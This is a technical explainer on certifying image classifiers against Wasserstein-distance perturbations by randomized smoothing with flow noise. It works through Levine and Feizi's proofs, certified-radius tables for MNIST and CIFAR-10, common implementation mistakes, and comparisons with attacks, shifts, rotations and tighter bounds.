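Such a description comes from work on comparing image features. In *An Efficient Earth Mover's Distance Algorithm for Robust Histogram Comparison* (2007), Ling and Okada looked for a faster way to compute W1, also called the earth mover's distance. They proved that with L1 ground distance it is enough to consider moves between adjacent pixels.

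Suppose a transport plan moves 0.1 of the mass two pixels right and one down. The L1 distance is 3, so the move adds 0.3 to the plan's total. Passing the same 0.1 along three links between adjacent pixels adds 0.1 per link, which is also 0.3 in total. Any transport plan can therefore be broken into steps between adjacent pixels without changing its total.

The proof must also show that single steps never give a total below the true distance. If a pixel both receives mass and passes it on, one direct move can replace the two. The direct move is never longer than the two combined, so the total cannot increase. Repeating this until no pixel both receives and sends mass gives an ordinary transport plan whose total is no larger than that of the original steps.

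This gives a smaller linear program. Write g(a→b) for the mass passed from pixel a to an adjacent pixel b. Then

W1(x, x′) = minimum over g ≥ 0 of the sum of all g(a→b),

subject to (mass sent by a) − (mass received by a) = xₐ − x′ₐ for every pixel a.

An MNIST digit needs 3,024 variables, one for each direction of each link, compared with 614,656 in the full transport plan. The result does not hold for L2 ground distance, because a diagonal move there is shorter than the route through adjacent pixels.

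### The flow and what it does to an image

Levine and Feizi combine the flows in the two directions of each link into one signed number, the net flow. If 0.3 goes right and 0.1 comes back, the net flow is 0.2. The flow δ is the list of net flows for all links, where positive values mean movement to the right or down. (In the description of dual projection, δ stood for a budget in raw intensity.) An image with n rows and m columns has n(m − 1) horizontal links and m(n − 1) vertical ones, or about 2nm links.

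The map Δ(x, δ) applies a flow to an image. Writing xᵢⱼ for the pixel in row i and column j, it is

Δ(x, δ)ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + δ↓(i−1, j) − δ↓(i, j) + δ→(i, j−1) − δ→(i, j).

Here δ↓(i, j) is the flow from pixel (i, j) to the one below, and δ→(i, j) is the flow to the one on its right. Flows across the border of the image are zero. Each number in δ is subtracted from one pixel and added to another, so the total mass stays the same. The certificate relies on the fact that applying δ and then δ′ gives the same image as applying δ + δ′ once.

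The central lemma is that the Wasserstein distance is the smallest l1 norm of any flow that turns one image into the other:

W1(x, x′) = minimum of ‖δ‖₁ over all δ with Δ(x, δ) = x′.

It follows from the linear program in two steps. Netting out opposite movements on a link gives the same image and never increases the total, so the smallest total over flows is no larger than the smallest over g. Conversely, the sign of each net flow shows which way the mass moves, so any δ can be rewritten as a g with the same total. A suitable flow always exists because each pixel can spread its mass over the whole image in the proportions of x′, and those moves can be broken into single steps.

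### The one-dimensional case

In a single row of pixels, exactly one flow turns a given image x into another image x′. The first pixel has only one neighbour, so its change in mass determines the flow on the first link. That flow and the second pixel's change in mass determine the flow on the second link, and so on along the row. The flow on link i equals the running total of x up to pixel i minus the running total of x′ up to the same pixel, so the lemma reduces to the shortcut with running totals.

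Levine and Feizi use this to turn images into points in a new space. They fix a reference image and describe every other image by the flow that produces it from the reference. Suppose the reference is (1, 0, 0), with all the mass in the first pixel. To produce the three-pixel row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a mass of 0.5 must cross the first link and 0.2 must cross the second, so the flow is (0.5, 0.2).

| Image | Pixel values | Flow from the reference | l1 distance from the original's flow |
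|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 moved one step | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 moved two steps | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.2 |

The last column matches the Wasserstein distances exactly. So in one dimension, certifying a classifier against Wasserstein perturbations is the same as certifying a classifier of flows against l1 perturbations.

### Laplace noise and the smoothing theorem

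Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues had already derived a guarantee for l1 perturbations in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). They adapted it from differential privacy, a method of adding noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. Their classifiers add Laplace or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to the size of the attack they are meant to withstand.

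The density of Laplace noise at a value t is exp(−|t|/b)/(2b), which has a sharp peak at 0 and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its standard deviation is σ = √2·b. If the centre moves by a distance d, the density at any point changes by a factor of at most exp(d/b) = exp(√2·d/σ). With independent noise on every link, these factors multiply and the distances add up, so shifting the whole flow by v changes the density by a factor of at most

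q = exp(√2‖v‖₁/σ).

The probability of any set of noisy flows changes by no more than this factor. That includes the set of flows whose images the base classifier labels "7". An attack that shifts the flow by v can therefore reduce the winning share p_A to no less than p_A/q and raise the runner-up's share p_B to no more than q·p_B. The winner stays ahead if p_A ≥ q²·p_B, and squaring q gives the factor in the theorem of Levine and Feizi: if

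p_A ≥ exp(2√2ρ/σ) · p_B,

then no image within Wasserstein distance ρ of x, with L1 ground distance, changes the smoothed classifier's answer. Solved for the radius, the condition is

ρ = (σ / 2√2) · ln(p_A / p_B).

For the earlier three-pixel row, with σ = 0.1 and two classes that receive 99% and 1% of the votes, the certified radius is 0.035 × ln 99, or about 0.16. It covers moving 0.1 of the mass by one step, a distance of 0.1, but not moving it by two steps. The longer move may also be harmless, because the bound assumes that the winner loses as many votes as possible while the runner-up gains as many as possible. Tighter bounds avoid this assumption.

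The theorem also holds for averaged scores between 0 and 1, but Levine and Feizi count votes in their experiments. They replace p_B with 1 − p_A, the combined share of all other classes, so they need to estimate only the winning share by sampling.

Levine and Feizi first call σ the "parameter" of the Laplace noise, but their colour proof and tables show that it is the standard deviation. Many software libraries instead take the scale b, which is σ/√2. Entering σ as the scale adds more noise than intended, and the certificate stays valid but is smaller than it could be. Putting the standard deviation into a formula written for b overstates the radius by 41%.

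### Two dimensions and circulating flow

A grid contains loops, so many different flows can produce the same image. For example, if a 2×2 image has (0.4, 0.2) in the top row and (0.3, 0.1) in the bottom row, 0.1 of the mass can move from the top left to the bottom right through the top right, through the bottom left, or half each way. All three flows have an l1 norm of 0.2 and produce the same image, with (0.3, 0.2) in both rows.

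Other flows move mass unnecessarily. Sending an extra 0.05 clockwise around all four pixels does not change the image, because each pixel receives as much as it passes on. If the 0.1 goes through the top right, this circulation raises the norm from 0.2 to 0.4.

An MNIST digit has 1,512 links, but its 784 pixel values have only 783 degrees of freedom because their total is fixed. The other 729 dimensions of the flow are circulation, one for each of the 27 × 27 blocks of four adjacent pixels. Ling and Okada's algorithm finds a loop-free minimum-cost flow, so its active links form a tree with at most 783 links. A minimum-cost flow need not be unique, as the 2×2 example shows.

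This might seem to spoil the certificate, since an image no longer corresponds to a single point in the space of flows. The proof still works because the noise is added to the flow and flows add up. Let x̃ be an attacked image within distance ρ of x. By the lemma, some flow v with ‖v‖₁ ≤ ρ turns x into x̃. Adding noise η to the flow of x̃ then gives

Δ(x̃, η) = Δ(Δ(x, v), η) = Δ(x, v + η).

So applying the shifted noise v + η to x gives the noisy copies of x̃. The shift has an l1 norm of at most ρ, and the argument about Laplace densities applies unchanged. One short flow is enough, even if longer ones lead to the same image. Levine and Feizi use a uniform grey image as the reference in their proof, but any reference gives the same vote shares, because the noisy copies depend only on the image.

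The bound may still be looser than in one dimension because it holds for every classifier of flows, including those whose output depends on circulation. An image classifier's output cannot depend on circulation, so the worst case in the proof may be impossible.

### Making the noisy copies

The algorithm never has to compute a transport plan, a flow between two images or a Wasserstein distance. For each noisy copy, it does the following:

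1. Divide the image by its total, so that the pixels sum to 1.
2. Draw an independent Laplace number with standard deviation σ for every link between adjacent pixels.
3. Subtract each number from the pixel on the left of the link, or above it, and add it to the pixel on the other side.
4. Give the result to the base classifier and record its label.

For the three-pixel row, noise of (0.05, −0.12) moves 0.05 of the mass to the right across the first link and 0.12 to the left across the second, giving (0.45, 0.47, 0.08).

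Noisy copies can have negative pixels. Noise of (−0.03, −0.25) turns the same row into (0.53, 0.52, −0.05), because the second link takes more from the last pixel than that pixel holds. This happens in practically every noisy copy of a real digit, because a digit has hundreds of black background pixels that start at 0, and symmetric noise makes each of them negative half the time. Wegel and colleagues likewise put the chance that a random flow gives a valid 28×28 image close to zero.

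This does not invalidate the certificate, because the theorem compares the labels of noisy arrays, which need not be displayable images. The base classifier must accept any numbers, and Levine and Feizi train theirs on images with the same kind of noise. The classifier may clip negative values before processing them. Unlike clipping at the end of an attack, this is harmless, because it counts as part of the base classifier and the theorem allows any base classifier.

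The proof does not apply as it stands if one redraws the noise until every pixel is in range, because doing so discards some noisy copies.

### Colour images

For a colour image, Levine and Feizi add independent noise to the flow within each channel. Their colour distance weights each channel by its share s_K of the mass. To apply the lemma, they scale each channel up to a total of 1, then scale the result back down. The flow and its l1 norm scale with the mass, so s_K cancels. The colour distance is therefore the smallest combined l1 norm of the three flows, and the theorem applies with the same formula.

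A CIFAR-10 image has 1,984 links in each channel, so each noisy copy uses 5,952 random numbers. The noise has the same σ in every channel, however much mass the channel contains, so in a picture with little blue, the blue channel becomes unreadable first as σ increases. Relative to its content, a channel with 10% of the mass receives over three times as much noise as one with a third of the mass.

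The certificate does not cover changes that turn one colour into another. Covering them would require adding links between each pixel's colour values and putting noise on those links too.

### Straight-line distance and higher exponents

To certify a radius ρ2 for L2 ground distance, Levine and Feizi replace ρ with √2·ρ2, which turns the exponent 2√2ρ/σ into 4ρ2/σ. With p as the lower bound on the winning share, the condition becomes

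p ≥ exp(4ρ2/σ) · (1 − p), or equivalently ρ2 ≤ (σ/4) · ln(p / (1 − p)).

Levine and Feizi refer to a formal proof of this step in the version they published in 2020. For example, σ = 0.01 and a vote share of 99% give ρ2 = 0.0115. For a digit whose pixels sum to 100, this is enough to move slightly more than one white pixel's mass by one step.

The certificate also covers distances with a higher exponent p. Levine and Feizi note in another proof that any move between different pixels has a length d of at least 1. Since d^p is then at least d, raising the exponent cannot reduce the total for a given plan, so every image within ρ under the higher exponent is also within ρ under W1.

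When a paper takes the p-th root of the total, the certified radius is a different number but covers the same perturbations. With p = 2, a certified W1 radius of 0.01 covers root distances up to √0.01 = 0.1.

All this assumes distance is measured in pixels. If positions are rescaled to give the image width 1, neighbouring pixels are less than one unit apart, and squaring such a distance makes it smaller. Exponents below 1 are not covered either, because they make long moves count for less than they do in W1.

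### Why flow noise harms the classifier less

Levine and Feizi compare their method with a simpler one that adds Laplace noise to each pixel independently and certifies an l1 radius for the pixel values. Moving mass m by at least one pixel lowers some pixels by a total of at most m and raises others by at most m, so the l1 change is at most twice the Wasserstein distance. A pixelwise l1 radius of 2ρ2 therefore guarantees a Wasserstein radius of ρ2. For equal σ and equal vote shares, the flow method certifies a Wasserstein radius √2 times as large for L2 ground distance and twice as large for L1.

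The measured advantage was greater than this, because the base classifier was more accurate with flow noise. On MNIST at σ = 0.01, its accuracy was 94.95% with flow noise and 89.32% with pixel noise. At σ = 0.02, it was 79.72% with flow noise and 67.08% with pixel noise.

Levine and Feizi explain this by considering the total brightness of a square patch of k × k pixels, which might show whether a stroke passes through that part of a digit. With independent pixel noise of variance σ², the patch total sums k² noise values, so its variance is k²σ². With flow noise, a link inside the patch only moves mass between two of its pixels, so the total stays the same. Only the 4k links that cross the patch's border change the total, so its variance is 4kσ², which grows with the patch's perimeter instead of its area.

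At equal σ, flow noise disturbs the patch total less than pixel noise does only if k is greater than 4. A single pixel has four links, so flow noise gives it four times the variance that pixel noise does. But the two methods certify different radii at equal σ. To certify the same ρ2 at the same vote share, pixel noise needs a σ √2 times as large, which doubles its variance. The last column of the table makes this adjustment, and all entries are multiples of the flow method's σ².

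| Patch side k | Flow noise | Pixel noise, same σ | Pixel noise, same certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 14 | 56 | 196 | 392 |

With equal radii, flow noise is better for any patch larger than 2×2. With L1 ground distance, pixel noise needs twice the σ, and flow noise is then better for every patch larger than a single pixel. (The 4k count assumes a patch away from the edge of the image. A patch in a corner has only 2k border links, and the whole image has none, so its total has no noise at all.)

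Individual pixels look much worse. In a digit whose pixel values sum to 100, noise with a σ of 0.01 moves about as much mass across each link as one white pixel holds, and an interior pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of twice the difference between black and white. The classifier's 95% accuracy on such images suggests it relies on broad shapes, where most of this noise cancels.

Flow noise distorts fine detail more than pixel noise does. It gives the brightness difference between two neighbouring pixels a variance of 10σ², compared with 2σ² for pixel noise of the same σ, or 4σ² for pixel noise with the same certified radius. A classifier that depends on thin edges or texture could therefore do worse with flow noise. The MNIST results support the patch argument for handwritten digits, but Levine and Feizi did not report the same comparison for CIFAR-10, where texture probably matters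 more.

### The noise as a graph Laplacian

Levine and Feizi do not work out the covariance of their noise, but it can be derived in a few lines. Wegel and colleagues write the flow map as

Δ(x, δ) = x + Aδ,

where A has a row for every pixel and a column for every link. Each column contains −1 for the pixel that a positive flow leaves, +1 for the pixel it enters, and 0 elsewhere. (It is safest to build A from this description, because the index formula printed in their paper misplaces some entries at the ends of rows.)

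The noise on each link is independent and has variance σ², so the covariance matrix is σ² times the identity. Multiplying the noise by A changes the covariance to σ²AAᵀ. The diagonal entry of AAᵀ for a pixel is its number of links: four in the interior, three on an edge and two in a corner. The entry for two adjacent pixels is −1, because their shared link adds to one what it takes from the other. All other entries are 0.

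This matrix is the graph Laplacian of the pixel grid, a standard description of how the points of a network are connected. For three pixels in a row, the covariance is σ² times

| | pixel 1 | pixel 2 | pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pixel 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| pixel 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| pixel 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Each row sums to zero because the noise never changes the total mass.

The Laplacian gives the amount of noise in any weighted sum of pixels, not just in a square patch. If a feature gives pixel i the weight vᵢ, its variance under flow noise is

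σ² × the sum of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all pairs of adjacent pixels i and j.

A patch total has weight 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, so each border link contributes 1 and the sum is 4k, as before. The sum is small when the weights vary smoothly and large when they alternate from one pixel to the next. In a checkerboard of +1 and −1 weights, every link contributes 4, so the variance is nearly eight times that of pixel noise with the same σ.

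The eigenvalues of the Laplacian show how the noise is distributed between coarse and fine patterns. On a 28×28 grid, the smoothest non-constant pattern, a gradual change from one side to the other, has about one eightieth of the variance it would have under pixel noise with the same σ. The finest pattern has almost eight times the variance it would have under pixel noise. Averaged over all pixels, flow noise has 3.9 times the variance of pixel noise, but most of that variance is in rapid changes between neighbouring pixels.

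## Running the certification and judging the radius

Wasserstein smoothing produces a certified radius by counting the labels a classifier gives to noisy copies of an image. In 2019, Levine and Feizi reached median radii of 0.0132 on MNIST and 0.000223 on CIFAR-10. Both are far smaller than the Wasserstein distance between an image and a copy shifted by one pixel.

### From votes to a radius

The procedure adapts the one that Cohen and colleagues designed for Gaussian noise:

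1. Train the base classifier on images with flow noise of standard deviation σ.
2. Make 1,000 noisy copies of the test image with the same σ and note the commonest label.
3. Make 10,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
4. Find p, a lower bound on the label's true vote share. At 95% confidence, p is the share at which a count this high would occur only 5% of the time.
5. Abstain if p is not above one half.
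6. Otherwise, report the label with the radius ρ2 = (σ/4) ln(p/(1 − p)).

The second batch has to be fresh because the first was used to pick the most frequent label. A label that comes first partly by luck has an inflated count in the first batch, so a lower bound computed from that count would be inflated too.

Suppose σ is 0.01 and 9,917 of the 10,000 copies get the chosen label. The lower bound is then about 0.99, and the radius is 0.0025 × ln 99, or about 0.0115. If only 5,050 copies got that label, the bound would fall just below one half and the procedure would abstain, even though the label won a majority of the sample.

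Levine and Feizi trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and the same network architectures as Wong and colleagues. Each image appeared once per pass through the data, with one draw of noise. To save time, they used the same draw for every image in a batch. This does not invalidate the certificate, which holds for any base classifier regardless of how it was trained. During certification, however, the 10,000 draws for an image must be independent of one another, or the bound on p fails.

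Each certificate takes 11,000 runs of the network, so certifying the 10,000 MNIST test images takes 110 million. A user who wants only a label can skip the radius. To predict labels alone, Levine and Feizi used 10,000 copies of each image and a related test that abstains when the vote is too close. Their accuracy figures come from that test.

### The limit set by the number of copies

Even a unanimous vote gives a finite radius. If the true share is p, all n copies agree with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 with n = 10,000 gives p = 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 0.9997. The largest radius the procedure can report is therefore

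(σ/4) × ln(0.9997/0.0003) ≈ 2.03σ.

For n copies and an error probability α, the ceiling is approximately (σ/4) ln(n / ln(1/α)). It grows with the logarithm of n, so using ten times as many copies raises it by only 0.58σ.

| Noisy copies | Ceiling at 95% confidence | Ceiling at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.03σ | 1.82σ |
| 100,000 | 2.60σ | 2.40σ |
| 1,000,000 | 3.18σ | 2.97σ |

The medians that Levine and Feizi report at their smallest noise levels equal this ceiling. Both values are 0.0101 on MNIST with σ = 0.005 and 0.000101 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.00005. The paper does not state this match, which comes from arithmetic on its published figures. A single misclassified copy would have lowered the MNIST radius to 0.0096, so the classifier must have labeled all 10,000 copies correctly for at least half of the digits. The number of copies limited these medians, and the classifier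 might have supported larger ones.

The number of copies also affects which noise level looks best. With 100,000 copies, the ceiling at σ = 0.005 rises to 0.0130, almost the same as the best published median, 0.0132 at σ = 0.01. With a million copies, it rises to 0.0159. A tester with more computing time may get a better radius from less noise, and should choose σ and the number of copies together.

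At 95% confidence, the bound on p may be too high for up to one image in twenty, though the radius may still be safe for such an image because the theorem is conservative. The 99.9% confidence that Cohen and colleagues used lowers the ceiling on the radius by only 0.21σ and is the better choice for a system in use.

### Mistakes that change the radius

Small coding mistakes can change the certified radius by a few per cent or by as much as a factor of a hundred. The table shows how some common ones affect the example with σ = 0.01 and 9,917 votes.

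| Mistake | Radius reported | Radius actually guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the noise with σ as the Laplace scale | 0.0115 | 0.0162 |
| Putting the standard deviation into the formula for the scale b, (b/(2√2)) ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.0162 | 0.0115 |
| Reporting the L1 radius ρ as ρ2 | 0.0162 | 0.0115 |
| Using the observed share 0.9917 as p | 0.0120 | 0.0115 |
| Adding the noise to an image whose pixels sum to 100 | 0.0115 | 0.000115 |

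The first mistake only makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, while the others make it larger than the proof allows. Using the observed share gives p = 1 and an infinite radius when the vote is unanimous, though it looks harmless here.

Skipping normalisation has a second effect: the classifier may then fail on dimmed images, which the certificate does not cover.

Comparisons between papers need the same care with units. Hu and colleagues multiply the budget by the number of pixels, so the MNIST radius of 0.0132 is about 10 on their scale.

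### The certified radii of 2019

The next table gives Levine and Feizi's MNIST results for flow noise and for independent Laplace noise on each pixel. The median radius is the largest ρ2 at which the procedure certifies the correct label for at least half of the test images.

| σ | Accuracy (%), flow noise | Median radius, flow noise | Accuracy (%), pixel noise | Median radius, pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
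| 0.005 | 98.71 | 0.0101 | 98.87 | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 97.98 | 0.0132 | 97.44 | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 93.99 | 0.0095 | 91.11 | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.22 | 0 | 61.44 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 49.41 | 0 | 34.92 | none |

The best median radius for flow noise is 0.0132, at σ = 0.01. That radius allows an attacker to move 1.32% of a digit's ink by one pixel, or the ink of about 1.3 white pixels if the digit's values sum to 100. Accuracy at this noise level is about one percentage point below an ordinary network's 98.9%. More samples would not have helped much. The median implies that roughly 39 in 10,000 noisy copies got a different label from the majority, and knowing that share exactly would raise the radius only to about 0.014.

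At higher noise levels, the loss of votes reduces the radius more than the larger σ increases it. At σ = 0.02, the median radius corresponds to a vote share of only 87%. At σ = 0.05, the smoothed classifier is right on 74% of the digits, although the base classifier labels only 44% of noisy copies correctly. Voting accounts for much of that difference, because the correct label needs only more votes than any other label. A certificate needs more than half of the votes, which probably explains how the median radius can be 0 while most answers are correct.

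The pixel-noise columns rest on the inequality ‖x − x′‖₁ ≤ 2W1(x, x′), which gives the radius

ρ2 = (σ/(4√2)) ln(p/(1 − p)).

The inequality cannot be improved in general. If an image has all its mass in one pixel and half of it moves to a neighbouring pixel, the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 and the pixelwise l1 change is 1. But the inequality is loose for longer moves, since moving the same mass ten pixels increases the Wasserstein distance to 5 and leaves the l1 change at 1.

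The best median certified radius is 0.0132 with flow noise and 0.0062 with pixel noise, a ratio of about 2.1. The formulas account for a factor of 1.41. The remaining factor of about 1.5 comes from the base classifier's better accuracy under flow noise, partly offset by the lower σ that suits pixel noise. The ratio is approximate because the best σ for either method could lie between the tested values.

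On CIFAR-10, the certified radii are much smaller and the loss of accuracy is larger.

| σ | Accuracy (%) | Median radius | Ceiling with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 87.01 | 0.000101 | 0.000101 |
| 0.0001 | 83.39 | 0.000179 | 0.000203 |
| 0.0002 | 77.57 | 0.000223 | 0.000406 |
| 0.0005 | 68.75 | 0.000209 | 0.00101 |
| 0.001 | 61.65 | 0.000127 | 0.00203 |

The best median comes with an accuracy of 77.6%, about 17 points below an ordinary network. The values of σ are small because they are shares of the whole image's mass. If the 3,072 colour values of a picture average 0.5, its total is 1,536, and σ = 0.0002 moves about 0.31 units of intensity across each link. An interior pixel has four links in each channel, so each of its colour values varies with a standard deviation of about 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with this much noise, the classifier gets three quarters of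 the pictures right.

Levine and Feizi observe that the CIFAR-10 radii are orders of magnitude smaller than the MNIST radii. The best medians differ by a factor of 59, but much of that gap comes from the unit used to measure the radius. In raw intensity, the CIFAR-10 radius allows about 0.34 units to move by one pixel, compared with 1.3 for the MNIST digit, a factor of about four.

### How the radius compares with attacks

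A smoothed classifier's vote count has no useful gradient, so Levine and Feizi attacked a softened version that averages the class probabilities over 128 noisy copies of the image. They followed the gradient of that average using projected Sinkhorn for up to 200 steps, enlarging the Wasserstein ball every ten steps. After each step, they tested the actual smoothed classifier with 10,000 noisy copies and counted an abstention as a success for the attack.

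On MNIST with σ = 0.01, the smoothed classifier withstood this attack better than an ordinary network. It also did better at every budget than a network trained to resist l∞ changes and one that first turned every pixel black or white. At small budgets, it beat the network that Wong and colleagues trained on Wasserstein attacks, but at large budgets that network did better. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.0002, the smoothed classifier was more robust than an ordinary network but less robust than the adversarially trained one.

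The median distance at which the attack succeeded was about a hundred times the median certified radius. Levine and Feizi concluded that the field needed both better certificates and better attacks. They also called their accuracy figures a lower bound, because the vote is random and the attacker gets many tries, so a close vote may go the wrong way by chance. The bound applies only to this attack, and a stronger one could push accuracy below it.

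The gap also depends on the strength of projected Sinkhorn, which later attacks easily outdid, so the 2019 gap does not measure how loose the certificate is. Hu and colleagues cut the average budget needed to fool an ordinary MNIST network by a factor of 3.4. If the budget needed against the smoothed classifier fell by the same factor, the gap would shrink from a hundredfold to about thirtyfold. This estimate is rough, because noise in the gradient may hinder the newer attacks more or less than it hindered projected Sinkhorn.

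The certified radius can also be compared with the budget at which attacks fool an undefended network. Under Wu and colleagues' dual projection attack, an ordinary MNIST network still classified 63% of digits correctly at a budget of 0.1. The certified median of 0.0132 is less than a seventh of that, so known attacks could not exploit most of the changes it rules out, even without a defence. On CIFAR-10, the same attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 30% at a budget of only 0.001. The certified median there is more than a fifth of this budget, so it is much closer to the distances at which attacks succeed. Although the CIFAR-10 certificate looks weaker, it may provide more useful protection, but with a larger loss of accuracy.

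### How the radius compares with shifts, rotations and blur

Hu and colleagues measured how far some familiar distortions move an image's mass, and tested whether adversarial training against Wasserstein attacks helps with them. Their trained models are not smoothed and have no certificates. In the table, distances are averages over the test set, other figures are accuracies in per cent, and blur is the kernel width in pixels.

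| Distortion | MNIST distance | Ordinary | Trained | CIFAR-10 distance | Ordinary | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.9 | 92.8 | 0 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| Shift by 5% of width | 1.0 | 97.8 | 91.2 | 1.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Shift by 10% | 2.2 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 2.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Shift by 20% | 4.2 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 3.7 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| Rotation by 5° | 0.5 | 98.5 | 91.0 | 0.8 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
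| Rotation by 10° | 0.8 | 97.7 | 88.7 | 1.6 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| Rotation by 20° | 1.5 | 91.9 | 79.1 | 2.8 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Blur, width 3 | 0.3 | 98.6 | 88.0 | 0.8 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| Blur, width 5 | 1.0 | 93.1 | 75.1 | 1.6 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Blur, width 7 | 1.6 | 62.4 | 58.4 | 2.2 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

The mildest distortion of a digit, a blur of width 3, moves the image over twenty times as far as the best median certified radius. A 5% shift moves it about 76 times as far as the best median radius on MNIST and 4,500 times as far on CIFAR-10, though the normalisation behind the CIFAR-10 distances is uncertain.

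No choice of settings closes this gap. Certifying a radius of 1.0 with 10,000 copies requires σ to be at least 0.49, and at σ = 0.5 the smoothed MNIST classifier gets only 23% of the digits right. Keeping σ at 0.01 would require the share of dissenting votes to be below e⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is too small to establish by sampling.

A distortion outside the certified radius does not always fool the classifier. An ordinary network correctly classifies 97.8% of the slightly shifted digits at a distance of 1.0, even though attacks fool it at an average distance of 0.135. The shift is only one of many possible changes at that distance, and an attacker searches for the worst one.

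Adversarial training helped most with blur on CIFAR-10, where it nearly doubled accuracy at widths 3 and 5. Hu and colleagues call this the only effective case, though the table also shows a gain of 6.5 points for CIFAR-10 rotations of 20°. In the remaining tests, the adversarially trained models did about the same as ordinary ones on the largest MNIST shift and worse on everything else, including MNIST blur at every width. So resistance to small Wasserstein attacks is a poor predictor of how a model handles the distortions that motivated the distance.

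Hu and colleagues hope that a defence against larger Wasserstein balls would also bring robustness to such distortions. That may be too much to expect, because a ball of radius 1.0 contains not only the one-pixel shift but also every image made by moving a tenth of the ink ten pixels, which could turn some digits into different ones.

Their other suggestion is to allow only smooth movement, in which neighbouring bits of mass travel together. One way is to limit the variance of the displacement,

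Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ ‖j − i‖² − ‖Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ (j − i)‖²,

where i and j stand for pixel positions and the total mass is 1. Shifting the whole image by one pixel gives a variance of 0, because everything moves by the same amount. Moving a tenth of the mass ten pixels in one direction gives 10 − 1 = 9, although both changes have a Wasserstein distance of 1. The drawback is that the limit is not convex, so it does not fit the existing projection methods. A simpler alternative is to blur the gradient before each attack step, which leaves only broad patterns of change. Hu and colleagues left both ideas for later work.

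### Certifying the distortion directly

A tester mainly concerned about a tilted or badly aimed camera can certify the angle or the shift itself. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) introduces transformation-specific smoothing, which adds noise to the parameters of the distortion instead of to pixels or flows. To certify shifts, the smoothed classifier shifts the image by many random amounts and takes a vote. An attacker who shifts the image first only moves the centre of those random shifts, so the usual argument about overlapping clouds gives a radius in pixels of shift.

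This works when two distortions in a row amount to a single larger one. Shifts behave this way if the gap they leave is filled by mirroring the image at its borders. Gaussian blur does too, because the squared kernel radii add. If the gap is filled with black instead, the rule fails, but one can test every whole-pixel shift, since there are only 197 of length 8 or less.

Rotation is harder because each turn requires interpolating between pixels, so two turns of 15° do not give quite the same image as one of 30°. Li and colleagues sample many closely spaced angles and use Gaussian pixel noise to certify an l2 radius around the image at each one. They then compute an upper bound on the l2 distance between the image at any angle and the image at the nearest sampled angle. If that bound is smaller than every certified radius, the prediction holds for all the angles in between.

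The table gives the share of 500 test images for which the answer was both correct and certified over the whole range, at 99.9% confidence.

| Distortion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 99.6% (up to 8 pixels) | 80.8% (up to 20 pixels) | 50.0% (up to 100 pixels) |
| Rotation | 97.4% (±50°) | 63.6% (±30°) | 30.4% (±30°) |
| Blur, by squared kernel radius | 90.6% (up to 36) | 63.6% (up to 16) | 51.6% (up to 36) |

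Shifting an image by eight pixels gives a Wasserstein distance of 8 if no ink falls off the edge, which is about 600 times the best median certified radius on MNIST. The direct certificates are also tight enough to be informative. For CIFAR-10 rotations within ±30°, the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy was 64%, and attacks left about 69% of the images correct, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. An undefended network's accuracy fell to 21%.

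These large ranges are possible because the attacker has little freedom. A rotation has one parameter and a shift has two, while a flow on an MNIST digit has 1,512. Within its small radius, the Wasserstein certificate covers an attacker who moves only part of one pen stroke, which a certificate for shifts does not.

Li and colleagues relax this restriction slightly by allowing other changes on top of the rotation. They certify 55.2% of the CIFAR-10 images against rotations within ±30° combined with brightness changes within ±20% and any further pixel change of l2 norm up to 0.05. A system that needs protection against both rotation and local movement of mass cannot rely on a separate certificate for each, because each certificate holds only for a classifier smoothed with its own kind of noise.

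## Obtaining larger or exact certificates

The radii certified in 2019 are small partly because the proof behind them is loose. The flow lemma turns every Wasserstein perturbation into an l1 change to the flow, so any guarantee against l1 changes can replace the one that Levine and Feizi used. Researchers have since developed sharper bounds, other kinds of noise and a method without randomness, though mostly for changes to pixel values. Analysing the network itself can also give a certificate, without any noise.

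### A tighter bound for the same votes

Levine and Feizi let the winning label's share of the votes shrink by a factor of q = exp(√2ρ/σ) while the combined share of all other labels grows by the same factor, and they certify up to the point where the two shares are equal. If the winner starts with 99% of the votes, the shares become equal at about 10% each. The proof allows for this case even though it cannot occur, since the two shares must add up to 100%.

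It is enough to follow the other labels. Their combined share starts at 1 − p and can grow to at most q(1 − p). The winner keeps its majority as long as this stays below one half, which gives

ρ = (σ/√2) · ln(1 / (2(1 − p))).

At p = 0.99, the radius for L1 ground distance is 2.77σ, compared with 1.62σ under the 2019 bound. The gain approaches a factor of two as the vote becomes unanimous and disappears as p falls to one half. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) credits the larger bound to Teng and colleagues, and *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives it as a special case of a more general method.

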